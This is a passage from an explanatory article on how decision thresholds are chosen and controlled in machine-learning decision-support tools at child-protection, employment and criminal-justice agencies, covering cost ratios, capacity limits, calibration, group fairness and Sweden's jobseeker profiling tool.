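# Case workers' control over decision thresholds in machine-learning decision support at public agencies

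## Scores, thresholds and case workers

A decision-support system is software that gives a public employee a score or a recommendation about a case and leaves the formal decision to that person. Child-protection agencies use such systems when they choose which reports of abuse to investigate, and public employment services use them to identify jobseekers who may need early help. The system converts a score into a recommendation using a decision threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes, for example from "close" to "investigate" or from "low risk" to "high risk". Case workers, who handle individual cases and make or prepare the decisions on them, work with thresholds every day but may have had no part in choosing them. Statisticians, software designers, lawyers and public administration scholars disagree about whether case workers should have a part in that choice.

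### From a phone call to a recommendation

Suppose a teacher phones a county's child-protection hotline about a seven-year-old who has twice come to school with bruises. The case worker who takes the call has to decide whether to send an investigator to the family ("screening in" the report) or close the report ("screening out"). American agencies received 4.365 million referrals in the federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post on the official figures. In 2017, one state screened in 16% of its referrals and another 98%, according to *Advancing the field of decision-making and judgment in child welfare and protection* (Fluke, López López and colleagues, 2020).

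If the county has a decision-support system, the case worker also sees a score. Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, describe how developers produce such scores for jobseekers, and the same method applies to a hotline. The developer gathers data on past cases, including the outcome that the agency wants to predict, and estimates a model that links this outcome to the other recorded facts. The model then predicts the outcome for each new case. For the hotline, the data would be several years of reports, each with the facts on file at the time (e.g. the children's ages and any earlier reports) and some later event that stands in for serious harm, such as a hospital admission for an injury.

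Such files are less reliable than they look. Munro (2019), in *Predictive analytics in child protection*, points out that professionals agree poorly on what counts as maltreatment and that agency records miss a large majority of the children who suffer it. Forms also lose detail. A yes/no question about drug use records the same answer for a parent who occasionally smokes marijuana after the children are asleep and one who injects heroin several times a day.

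The score is the number that the model assigns to a case. It may be a probability or only a rank, for example from 1 to 10. Suppose the teacher's report scores 14%. The case worker can read this as a 14% chance of serious harm only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 14% of cases with a score of 14% have the predicted outcome. But calibration alone does not help the case worker tell one family from another. A model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every report the same score, equal to the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have the outcome.

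If the threshold is 20%, the teacher's report falls below it, and the case worker's screen shows a recommendation to close. If the threshold is 8%, the screen shows a recommendation to investigate the same report. The agency could also use both thresholds to divide the scores into three bands, or ranges, each shown on the screen as one category. The teacher's report would then be labelled "medium", and the case worker might never learn whether its score was 9% or 19%.

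Software can set a default as well as recommend a decision. A default is the decision that takes effect unless a person changes it, such as when a report below the threshold closes automatically at the end of the shift unless somebody intervenes. Unlike a recommendation, it requires no action from a busy case worker. Körtner and Bonoli also describe a looser arrangement, in which case workers weigh the prediction among other factors when they decide whom to attend to. Each case worker still has to choose a cut-off. The score at which case workers actually switch from one decision to the other is the effective threshold, whatever the official one may be.

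### What each threshold costs

Some mistakes will occur wherever the threshold is set. *Ethical Analysis* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), an ethics review of one American hotline tool, acknowledges that this is true of every predictive risk model. The mistakes are either false positives, which are cases that were flagged but did not need to be, or false negatives, which are cases that needed a flag but did not get one.

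In an invented example of the trade-off, the county receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 (a base rate of 10%) would end in serious harm if nobody stepped in. The high threshold of 20% flags 200 reports for investigation, and the lower threshold of 8% flags 400.

| Of 1,000 reports | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged, and would end in serious harm | 60 | 85 |
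| Flagged needlessly (false positives) | 140 | 315 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 40 | 15 |
| Rightly left alone | 760 | 585 |
| Share of the 100 harmful cases caught (sensitivity) | 60% | 85% |
| Share of the 900 harmless cases left alone (specificity) | 84% | 65% |
| Share of flagged reports that would end in harm | 30% | 21% |

Moving from the high threshold to the lower one adds 200 investigations and finds 25 more children in danger. The other 175 investigations go to families where no serious harm would have occurred, which is seven needless investigations for every additional child found. The teacher's report belongs to this middle group of 200. The county cannot decide from these figures alone whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile. A formula for the best threshold exists, but somebody must first decide how serious each error is relative to the other. Munro treats choosing a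 risk threshold as a judgement as well as a technical matter, since with a given tool an agency can miss fewer children only by wrongly identifying more families.

A false negative leaves a child in danger, and the public harshly criticizes professionals when a child they left at home is later killed. The harm from a false positive is less visible and easier to underrate. Being on file with children's services can count against a family. Munro reports that during an English trial of a national children's database, one head teacher illegally used it to screen out applicants with a history of contact with social care.

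A real agency also couldn't fill in the table this completely. Once it removes a child from home, it never finds out whether the prediction of harm was right. If it mistakenly leaves a child with a low score at home, it usually learns this only when somebody reports the family again. "Needless" is also hard to define, since an investigation that finds no danger may still lead a struggling family to some help.

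Budgets and staffing often determine the threshold before anyone has weighed the errors. *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, describes a common rule for allocating scarce public services, under which the agency ranks people by predicted outcome and intervenes for the top *k*, where *k* reflects the staff and funds available. A threshold set this way is a capacity threshold. If the county can investigate 200 of every 1,000 reports, it gets the results in the left-hand column of the table, including 40 missed children, whether or not anyone thinks that number acceptable. Under strict ranking, the recommendation on the teacher's report also depends on who else callers reported that week.

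People most often misread the bottom row of the table. Seven in ten of the reports above the high threshold would not end in serious harm, so a case worker who takes "high risk" to mean "probably dangerous" will be wrong more often than not. Munro (2004), in *A simpler way to understand the results of risk assessment instruments*, gives a similar problem: 20% of families are abusive, an instrument identifies 90% of those and correctly clears 80% of the rest, and a family tests positive. Most medical practitioners who face questions like this put the chance that the positive result is correct between 70% and 90%, but here it is 53%. The answer is much easier to see by counting families. Of 100 families, 20 are abusive and 18 of those test positive, as do 16 of the other 80, so 18 of the 34 families that test positive are abusive.

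The respondents overlook the base rate, which can drastically change how well a threshold works. Munro applies a published instrument for screening referrals, with a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 74%, to 1,000 referred families, assuming that 400 are abusive. It correctly flags 276 abusive families and wrongly flags 156 others. Among 1,000 families from the general population, of which perhaps 4 are abusive, the same instrument flags about 3 of the 4 and 259 others. A threshold that works tolerably on a hotline could therefore be useless for screening all parents of newborns, even if neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

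### Who can move the line

The teacher's report involves several people. The developer, who may work for a university, a company or the agency itself, builds the model and picks the outcome it predicts. Agency management decides whether to use the system and what should happen after a flag. A supervisor is responsible for a team of case workers. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) studied a child welfare agency in Wisconsin where each supervisor had six to eight case managers and about 140 cases. The case worker takes the teacher's call. The child and the parents have the most at stake, and at this point they may not know that a report exists.

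"Control" over the threshold can refer to four different powers that these people may hold. The first is setting it, which is a decision about all 1,000 reports at once. The second is changing it later. An agency may have chosen 20% when it bought the system and find two years on that only the vendor can alter the figure, or that no one is responsible for reviewing it. The third is overriding the system, which means departing from its recommendation or default in one case. The case worker who sends an investigator to the seven-year-old's home despite the 14% score has overridden the system, but it will still mark the next report with a score of 14% for closure.

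The fourth power is changing the inputs so that a case lands on the other side of the threshold. Our case worker, unsure whether an old note about the family describes an injury, might enter "previous injury: yes", which raises the score to 21%. The threshold doesn't change and no override appears in the log, so on paper the case worker's decision matches the system's output.

Saxena and Guha found that case workers at a Wisconsin child welfare agency often changed the scores they entered into an algorithm. Over two years they observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff, many of whom worked with the algorithm. It uses case workers' answers to a 104-item assessment of a foster child's needs and strengths to calculate a level of foster care from 1 to 5 and the rate that the state pays the foster parents. One staff member described a child who fell into manic depression every year around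 the holidays, which meant a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. The assessment covered only the past 30 days and couldn't account for a crisis that staff expected. "So we edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs," she explained. Others raised scores to keep a good foster home from giving up a child, or changed them because the recommended type of placement had no vacancies. New case workers learned from experienced ones how to do this without raising suspicion.

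It is hard to say how far this extends to hotlines, because the study covers one agency, only two of its interviewees were case managers, and foster payments create an incentive that a hotline lacks. But the drawback of this fourth power would be the same anywhere. Management could learn from overrides that the threshold is in the wrong place, whereas an edited answer leaves a false record, and any model later trained on those records will learn from it.

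An agency can therefore truthfully tell the public that its staff are free to depart from any recommendation, even if those staff have no say in where the threshold is set.

### Discretion at the front line

The standard account of how front-line staff use such freedom is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which predates these systems. Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Officials higher up fix the levels of benefits and the categories of eligibility, but the rules leave much open, and large caseloads force workers to invent routines to get through the day. Lipsky argued that their individual decisions together become the agency's policy. In the example of the 1,000 reports, if the county's case workers overrode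 the system on every report between 8% and 20%, the county would be operating the lower threshold, whatever number its managers had approved. A threshold also moves discretion upwards, since whoever sets it decides in advance a question that case workers used to answer call by call. Lipsky says less about discretion at that level. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* criticises his account for paying too little attention to managers, who have significant discretion of their own.

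### The older meaning of "threshold"

Social workers used the word "threshold" long before they were given scores, to mean the point at which professionals judge that the state should step in or that a family qualifies for a service. *Threshold Decisions in Social Work* (Turney, Alfandari and colleagues, 2024) describes such decisions as placing a situation on one side of a line or the other. Law and guidance define this line in words rather than numbers. In England, the Children Act 1989 obliges a local authority to make enquiries when it has "reasonable cause to suspect" that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. *A case study of long term work with five families* (Wilkins and Meindl) starts from this duty. Local guidance such as Portsmouth Children's Services' *Threshold Document* arranges children's needs along a continuum, with services becoming more specialised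 as need increases. Lawyers use the term more narrowly. *What does 'threshold criteria' mean?* (Phillimore) explains that the "threshold criteria" are the facts a local authority must prove before a court can make a care or supervision order.

A call can meet one kind of threshold and not the other. Unexplained bruises on two occasions might well give reasonable cause to suspect significant harm even if the family's score were 4%. A family with a long history in the files could score 30% on a call about a child who is often late for school, though the allegation itself may give no such cause. This can happen because the score is an estimate of how often harm followed in past cases that looked similar in the data, while the professional judges whether what the caller described justifies intruding on this family.

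Training slides from the Utah Courts separate the assessment of a situation, which yields a level of concern, from the threshold at which the decision-maker acts on it. Two case workers can therefore agree on how worrying a report is and still disagree about whether to investigate. Thresholds also differ between offices. In *Networked Decisions*, Keddell and Hyslop interviewed child protection social workers at three sites in New Zealand and traced differences in thresholds between the sites to factors including workload, resources and what each site's manager regarded as an acceptable type of case.

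*Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision Making* (Gibbs et al., 2025) cites several studies in which child welfare workers' decisions varied even with standardized assessment tools. Some of this variation is appropriate. Fluke and colleagues would expect practitioners to respond differently to similar cases if good foster families were scarce in one area and plentiful in another, and would worry if they did not. A single threshold for every office would produce the same recommendation for cases with the same score, even where there are good reasons to treat them differently.

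## How a threshold should be chosen, in theory and in official guidance

Decision theorists have a formula for choosing between thresholds such as the county's 8% and 20%. It requires a calibrated probability for each case and a judgement about how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a report would end in serious harm if nobody stepped in. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative (a missed child) and C_FP the cost of a false positive (a needless investigation). These costs include harm to the child, the family and anyone else, as well as money. If the county closes the report, its expected cost is p × C_FN. If it investigates, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the investigation is a mistake only when no harm was coming. The county should therefore investigate when

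p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so the county doesn't need to put a value on either. If a missed child is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, and the teacher's report, at 14%, goes to an investigator. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) traces the formula to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 work on medical decisions. Elkan derived it again for machine learning in 2001.

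The rule can also be applied in reverse, because anyone who uses a threshold t acts as if a miss were (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false alarm. The county's 20% threshold implies a ratio of 4 to 1, and its 8% threshold a ratio of 11.5 to 1. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 8% added seven needless investigations for every additional child found, so the county should prefer the lower threshold only if it considers a missed child more than seven times as bad as a needless investigation.

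Dominitz and Manski define each cost as the difference in welfare between acting and not acting, so C_FN includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, less the harm done by acting. Suppose that abuse does 100 units of harm to a child and that an investigation does 1 unit of harm to any family. If investigations always prevented the abuse, C_FN would be 100 − 1 = 99 and the threshold 1%. If they prevented it in one case out of ten, C_FN would be 10 − 1 = 9 and the threshold 10%. An agency that considers how harmful the abuse is but not how often its investigators can stop it will set its threshold too low.

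Developers who never ask how to weigh false positives against false negatives still give each a relative weight. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court (2014)* points out that the usual logistic regression software weights the two errors equally, which is rarely what the people affected want. Equal weights give a threshold of 50%, and very few hotline reports might score that high.

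Counting total errors makes the same assumption. Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven (2019), in *Statistical profiling in public employment services*, an OECD working paper, describe a Swedish comparison of a model with case workers. The model correctly identified more of the jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment, but it also wrongly flagged a particularly large number of others. The total number of wrong decisions was about the same for both. Whether the model did better depends on how the employment service weighs a neglected jobseeker against a wasted place on a programme. (The comparison is weak evidence in any case, since the case workers may already have seen the model's output.)

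Any threshold on a calibrated score implies a ratio between the harm to a frightened family and the harm to an injured child, so an agency can't avoid comparing them by refusing to name a ratio. Some people object to making this comparison at all. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note this criticism of cost-benefit analysis in general, and it has some force here, because no experiment could show that the right ratio is nine and not six.

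### When capacity sets the threshold

Under the capacity rule, the threshold is the score of the last case the agency has the staff to handle. If that case has a probability of 30%, the agency is treating a miss as only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (0.7 / 0.3), and perhaps nobody at the agency would defend that figure.

The implied ratio also changes with the number of investigators and the number of calls, even when nobody's values change. If two of the county's investigators resign and the threshold rises from 20% to 30%, the implied ratio falls from 4 to 2.3. During the school holidays, when teachers stop calling, the threshold might drop to 12% and the ratio would rise above 7.

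The capacity rule can still be sensible. If the county can only make 200 investigations, it has to choose 200 reports somehow, and it makes sense to take the riskiest as long as investigators do the most good there. Each needless investigation also uses up a visit that another family could have had, which the simple version of the cost rule leaves out.

An agency can avoid mistaking its capacity threshold for a judgement about safety by working out the cost threshold as well. With a cost threshold of 10% and a capacity threshold of 20%, the county would investigate every report in between, including the teacher's, if it had the staff. Managers can count these reports and take the number to whoever sets the budget. If the capacity threshold is lower than the cost threshold, the county has investigators to spare, and it should give them other work rather than send them to families for whom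 a visit does more harm than good.

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer 2025), a study of the Swedish Public Employment Service, uses one model to choose the threshold with and without a budget constraint. With the constraint, the service has places for a fixed share of jobseekers and raises the threshold until the number assigned fits. Without it, the best threshold is zero, so everyone for whom a programme does more good than harm should get one.

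### When the score is not a probability

The cost rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so it fails if the score isn't a probability. In Sweden in 2022, the employment service's algorithm gave each jobseeker a score between 0 and 1 by adding the predicted probability of full-time work within six months to that of part-time work. Jobseekers below a cut-off, which was 0.2 for roughly the first six to eight months of unemployment, received a recommendation for a programme. Rambjer warns that the score isn't a probability, so it would be meaningless to treat 0.2 as a 20% chance of finding a job and calculate from it how the service weighs its two errors.

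The register used to train the model was also incomplete. When the Swedish service checked its files by hand, it found that 20–25% of them contained notes of a job or full-time studies that nobody had entered in the register. Even a prediction perfectly calibrated to that register would therefore have understated jobseekers' real chances.

Ranks have a similar problem. If a hotline tool scores families from 1 to 10 in equal groups, a county that sets the threshold at 9 knows that it will flag a fifth of all reports, but not how many of those would end in harm. A badly calibrated percentage is more deceptive because it looks like the right kind of number. If only 12% of the reports scored at 20% end in serious harm, a county with a 20% threshold believes that it is treating a miss as 4 times as bad as a false alarm, when the true figure is 7.3. The scores also stop being ordinary probabilities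 if the developer has already weighted misses more heavily in training. A county that then applied the cost rule would count the extra weight on misses twice.

An agency can partly correct this by finding the share of past cases scoring close to the threshold that had the outcome, and using that share in the formula. This requires reliable outcome data, which the agency doesn't have for families in which it intervened. The capacity rule is more robust because it only requires the scores to rank cases in the right order.

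A model can also be calibrated on average but wrong about particular kinds of case. Suppose it estimates a 14% risk for two equally large groups of families, whose true risks are 4% and 24%. With a threshold of 10%, the county investigates both groups when it should investigate only the second. No other threshold would separate them.

Dominitz and Manski study what to do with models that are wrong in this way, using maximum regret as their measure. Regret is the welfare lost compared with the decision the planner would make knowing the true probabilities, and maximum regret is the largest such loss in any situation the planner can't rule out. In one of their computed examples, with four kinds of person and equal costs for the two errors, a planner with no data has a maximum regret of 0.50. A correct model with the textbook threshold of 50% reduces this to zero. A logit model, which forces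 the risks into a shape that may not fit them, reduces it to 0.31 with the same threshold and to 0.26 with a threshold of 60%.

Moving the threshold helps a little, but most of the loss comes from the model. These are worst cases from a simulation, not estimates for any agency. When Dominitz and Manski assume the true risk never falls from one kind of person to the next, the logit model's maximum regret at the 50% threshold is only 0.05.

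Their analysis also bears on whether an agency can separate building a model from choosing its threshold. If the model is correct, one person can build it and another can choose the threshold afterwards without making the results worse. If the model is wrong, choosing both together sometimes gives better results. A county that buys a model from a vendor and lets its own managers or case workers choose the threshold is therefore relying on the model being roughly right.

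### Risk, need and benefit

Both the cost rule and the capacity rule usually rank people by risk. But an employment service spends money on jobseekers to change their outcomes, and those with the worst prospects aren't necessarily the ones a programme helps most.

Rambjer's payoff rule takes both into account. Let y0 be a jobseeker's chance of finding work alone and y1 the chance with a programme, so that the benefit of the programme is γ = y1 − y0. The service should assign the programme when

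α(1 − y0) + (1 − α)γ > s.

The first term is need, which grows as the jobseeker's own prospects get worse, and the second is benefit. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much the service values need relative to benefit. The threshold s depends on the budget.

In a hypothetical example, two jobseekers are competing for the last place on a programme. The first has a 20% chance of finding work without the programme and 25% with it. The second has a 50% chance without it and 70% with it. If α is 0.5, their payoffs are 0.425 and 0.35, so the first jobseeker gets the place. If α is 0.2, the payoffs are 0.20 and 0.26, so the second gets it. A risk score uses only their chances without the programme, so it ranks the first jobseeker higher whatever the service's priorities are.

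Rambjer shows that ranking by risk is the best policy if the benefit of a programme always shrinks as a person's own chances improve. Some decisions easily meet this condition. Detaining a defendant before trial prevents whatever offence the defendant would have committed outside, so it prevents the most crime among the riskiest defendants. The condition is much less plausible for job programmes. Existing studies tend to find larger effects for jobseekers with poorer prospects, but they compare broad groups, such as people above and below the median risk. A threshold has to separate individuals with similar risks, and these studies can't show that the pattern holds at that level.

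Agencies often haven't decided which of the two goals they want to pursue. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues observe that an agency may prioritize high-risk jobseekers because it believes early help works best for them or because it believes they deserve more help. Politics can also override both goals. Desiere and colleagues report that until October 2018, the employment service in Flanders aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve, even though a young jobseeker there was more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same education.

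Changing what the model predicts can matter more than moving the threshold. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of American tax audits. A model that ranks taxpayers by the probability that they misreported their income selects different people for audit than one that ranks them by the amount misreported, and no threshold on the first model would produce the second model's list. Ranking by amount also distributes audits much more equitably.

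Agencies still use risk, mainly because they can estimate it. Estimating γ takes either a randomised experiment or very detailed records of who received which programme and why, and Rambjer considers this especially demanding in employment services, where case workers have allocated programmes at their discretion. In child protection, an agency could hardly justify withholding investigations at random. Past help also distorts the risk estimates. If an agency used to give its best programmes to a certain kind of jobseeker, those people will look less at risk in the data than they would be without the programmes, and some may score on the wrong side of the threshold.

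### One threshold for groups with different base rates

Suppose the county receives 1,000 reports about each of two groups of families. In group A, 10% of the reports would end in serious harm, and in group B, 15% would. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score takes only two values, 5% and 30%, and it is calibrated in both groups. The county applies its 20% threshold to everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
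|---|---|---|
| Reports that would end in serious harm | 100 | 150 |
| Reports flagged | 200 | 400 |
| Share of flagged reports that would end in harm | 30% | 30% |
| Harmless families flagged | 140 of 900 (16%) | 280 of 850 (33%) |
| Children in danger missed | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |

A flag indicates the same risk in both groups, yet a harmless family in group B is twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A, and a child in danger in group A is twice as likely to be missed as one in group B. This happens even though nobody has treated the groups differently, because group B has more families with high scores, most of them harmless.

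The county could use separate thresholds to equalize the two groups' false positive rates. To lower group B's rate to 16%, it would have to close about 211 reports with a 30% chance of serious harm, and it would miss about 63 more children in danger. The share of group B's children in danger who are missed would rise from 20% to 62%, well above group A's 40%, so the groups would have equal false positive rates but unequal miss rates. The county could instead raise group A's rate to 33% by investigating about 165 more of that group's low-scoring families. It would find about eight more children in danger and conduct 19 or 20 needless investigations for each.

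The cost rule supports a single threshold here, since a 30% risk is equally serious in both groups and the two errors cost the same. Rambjer's definition of fairness leads to a similar result. It requires the same payoff for the last jobseeker given a place in each group, but doesn't require equal error rates.

But that argument holds only if a score means the same thing for both groups, and the data may prevent that. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a health-care model that used expected spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients generated lower costs than White patients with the same needs, so the model underestimated how ill they were. In that situation, a single score threshold sets a different threshold of real need for each group, and separate score thresholds could correct the error. Agencies can notice such gaps only if they examine each group separately, as *Almost Politically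 Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment (2019)* does by tabulating errors for White and Black offenders. If the recorded outcome is biased, however, the table will contain the same bias.

Under the cost rule, thresholds should also differ between groups when the costs differ. A baby can't tell a teacher about being hit, so closing a baby's report by mistake may be worse than closing a teenager's with the same score. In an extreme example from Dominitz and Manski, the ideal thresholds for four equally large groups are 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. Even with correct probabilities, the best common threshold has a maximum regret of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for a planner who ignores the data and decides by group alone. Separate thresholds reduce the maximum regret to zero. If the ideal thresholds were 8% and 12%, a common threshold of 10% would have a maximum regret of only 0.02, and an agency might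 reasonably prefer the simpler rule.

Employment services already make exceptions of this kind. The Austrian service assigns jobseekers under 25 to its middle tier of support even if they score low. In Sweden the cut-off depends on how long someone has been unemployed. Newly arrived immigrants and some long-term unemployed people have their own, less restrictive cut-offs. Rambjer finds that the Swedish algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their prospects as a group warranted.

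### Asking officials for a ratio

No data set contains the cost ratio, so somebody has to ask for it. American criminal justice agencies have been asked several times. In the best-documented case, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department set a ratio of 10 to 1 for a model by Richard Berk and colleagues that forecast murders and attempted murders by people on probation or parole.

In *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, Seed (2009) accepted this ratio for the sake of argument but disputed how Berk's team had used it. The team assumed it had applied the ratio properly because the model produced roughly ten false positives for every false negative. Seed replied that each person has to be judged separately against the threshold, which is 9.1% for a ratio of 10 to 1. In a validation sample of 33,190 people, 348 of whom were later counted as cases of murder or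 attempted murder, the model missed 198 and wrongly flagged 2,193. If each miss counts as ten false alarms, these errors are equivalent to 4,173 false alarms, compared with 3,480 if nobody had been flagged.

The model flagged 2,343 people and was right about 150 of them, or 6.4%, which is below the 9.1% that the department's own ratio required. In the invented county, the ratio of error counts also differs from the ratio of harms that the threshold implies. The 8% threshold produces 21 false positives for every false negative (315 and 15) but implies that a false negative is 11.5 times as bad as a false positive. An agency that compares its error counts with its chosen ratio may therefore wrongly believe that the system reflects its values.

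Seed suggested that the ratio might be too low, rather than recommending that nobody be flagged. At about 15 to 1, the model would have done as well as flagging nobody, and at higher ratios it would have done better. The officials quite possibly cared more about missed murders than their first answer implied, and seeing the consequences worked out might have led them to revise it.

The right ratio also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Seed described a false positive as someone held in prison unnecessarily, but the department used its forecasts to decide how closely to supervise people in the community. A ratio that is acceptable when being flagged means a few extra appointments would be far too high if it meant a prison sentence, even though the predicted crime is the same.

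Other projects have used very different ratios. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets (2020)* weighted one missed violent offender the same as eight false alarms. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data (2021)* used the 5 to 1 target that stakeholders had specified. For a later Philadelphia tool, which predicts serious crimes within two years, officials chose 2.6 to 1, according to a 2013 article from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. Officials responsible for arraignments (first court appearances) provisionally chose 1 to 1 for the project in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* reversed the usual order, counting a false positive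 as twice as bad as a miss because the jail was short of space.

| Event forecast | False alarms that equal one miss | Threshold under the cost rule | Origin of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder or attempted murder, Philadelphia | 10 | 9% | Probation department |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 8 | 11% | Policy choice |
| Violent re-arrest on probation | 5 | 17% | Stakeholders |
| Serious crime, Philadelphia | 2.6 | 28% | Agency officials |
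| Re-arrest after arraignment | 1 | 50% | Officials, provisionally |
| Missed court date | 0.5 | 67% | Researchers, as an illustration |

The thresholds in the table come from applying the cost rule to calibrated probabilities, and the projects didn't necessarily use them. Some of the spread is reasonable, since a murder is worse than a missed court date, but the consequences for the people scored are large. Of the forecasts of violence made with the ratio of 8 to 1, 85% were wrong. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* attributes this to a trade-off set by policy, but anyone who reads "violent" on a screen without knowing the ratio will probably take it for a statement about the offender.

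It is also unclear how far officials based the later Philadelphia ratio of 2.6 on a view about harm. The National Institute of Justice reports that they spent weeks examining caseloads and staffing levels, then decided that about 15% of people on probation should count as high-risk. Because fixing the share of people flagged largely fixes the balance of errors for a given model, the ratio may reflect how many people the department could supervise closely more than how officials compared a serious crime with needless supervision.

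Officials might answer more carefully if asked about cases rather than an abstract ratio. The county could ask how many needless investigations its staff would accept to find one more child in danger, and convert the answer into a threshold (nine gives 10%). Health economists estimate how people value different states of health from surveys that ask them to choose between alternatives. Dominitz and Manski mention such surveys as a source of the welfare figures their formula requires. A survey could include case workers and families as well as managers, and would show how much they disagree, unlike a single number agreed in a meeting.

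Disagreement matters in practice because case workers don't have to use the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* cites Cowgill and Stevenson's argument that building particular social preferences into a prediction can backfire, because final decision-makers who don't share those preferences may ignore the prediction altogether.

### What the guidance covers

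The National Institute of Justice used the Philadelphia project to advise other agencies on building similar tools. Its article says that agency officials, "not statisticians", must decide in advance how to balance false positives against false negatives. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the tool's developers, explains that an agency's leaders have to live with the consequences of any error once the tool is in use. Officials may consider resources, staffing, policy and politics, and the institute tells each jurisdiction to work out its own ratio because there is no single right answer.

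The article doesn't recommend that officials write down their reasons, set a date for reviewing the ratio, or tell the officers who supervise people on probation what the ratio is. Nor does it recommend giving those officers a part in choosing the ratio, although they too have to deal with the errors. According to its disclaimer, the findings are the author's and not necessarily the official position of the Department of Justice, so an agency that ignored the article would not break any rule.

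For employment services, Desiere and colleagues recommend that countries assess a profiling tool's accuracy and also the costs and benefits of the decisions based on it. They add that few empirical studies have done this. They also recommend involving frontline staff in developing, testing and rolling out a new system. An agency that followed both recommendations could reasonably include its case workers in discussing the cut-off.

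Some medical guidelines are more specific and state both the threshold and the action. Dominitz and Manski cite the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which has recommended that doctors consider preventive medication when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. A reader can work out that this threshold implies that missing a chance to prevent cancer is about 59 times as bad as giving needless medication, and can object if that seems wrong.

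Wisconsin's schools had much less guidance. The state's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, predicted whether pupils in grades 6 to 9 would graduate on time. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, by the system's developer, Knowles, reports that nearly 225,000 pupils received a prediction at the start and end of each school year. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and collected no systematic data on what the schools did. A false positive might have meant a friendly conversation with a counsellor at one school and a place in a remedial class at another. Without knowing which, nobody could have estimated how much harm a false positive did, so the state could not have used the cost rule to set its threshold.

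## Who sets and changes thresholds in practice

Sweden's Public Employment Service changed its thresholds several times between 2020 and 2022, and researchers have recorded the changes and the reasons for them. In 2019 the government told the service to develop a statistical tool to make its assessments of jobseekers more consistent and accurate. A political agreement that year also moved the coaching of jobseekers to private companies, while the service cut staff and closed local offices.

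In March 2020 the service launched Prepare and Match, a programme in which jobseekers choose a private provider to coach them for up to a year. It began in 32 municipalities and covered the whole country by the end of 2021. The new tool recommends who should take part. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson call it BÄR in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (2024), but Bennmarker, Lundin and colleagues note in *Krom* (2021), an early study of the programme, that Bär is strictly the name of the case-management system that contains the tool.

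### How the tool sorts jobseekers

The tool estimates each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. The service trained its model, a neural network, on 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years. The inputs include age, gender, education, past unemployment, and the unemployment rate and median income of the jobseeker's postal area. Rambjer reports that the service had little usable data about individuals and relied heavily on these local figures, so the model distinguishes poorly between jobseekers who live in the same area.

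A higher score means a jobseeker is closer to the job market, so the service offers help to people below a threshold rather than above one. Two thresholds divide the scores into three bands. Jobseekers above the upper threshold count as too close to the job market to need the Prepare and Match programme, and the tool recommends that they search on their own using digital services. It recommends Prepare and Match for those between the two thresholds. Those below the lower threshold count as too far from the job market, and the tool recommends more intensive support for them, such as vocational training.

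The service splits the middle band again, into levels A, B and C, and pays providers more for jobseekers with poorer prospects. Egebark, Laun and colleagues (2024) report in their evaluation of the programme, *En effektutvärdering av arbetsförmedling med fristående leverantörer*, that a provider could earn at most 34,820 kronor for a jobseeker at level A and 61,760 kronor for one at level C. A small difference in score can therefore nearly double the maximum payment if it moves someone from level A to level C.

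The recommendation also depends on how long someone has been out of work. The service designed the model for people who have just registered, so the model does not use the length of the current unemployment spell, although this is one of the best predictors of finding a job. To compensate, the service sets higher thresholds for longer spells. Under the December 2021 settings, a jobseeker with an estimated 50% chance of work who had been unemployed for 500 days got a recommendation for Prepare and Match. In 2022, a newly registered jobseeker with the same estimate was far above the threshold of 0.2 and got a recommendation to search alone.

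A person's recommendation can therefore change just because time has passed. That is reasonable in principle, since someone still looking for work after a year probably has worse prospects than the model assumed on the first day. But Bennmarker and colleagues found that the thresholds handled time poorly in 2020. Some long-term unemployed people with very low chances of finding work got places in a programme meant for people with moderate chances.

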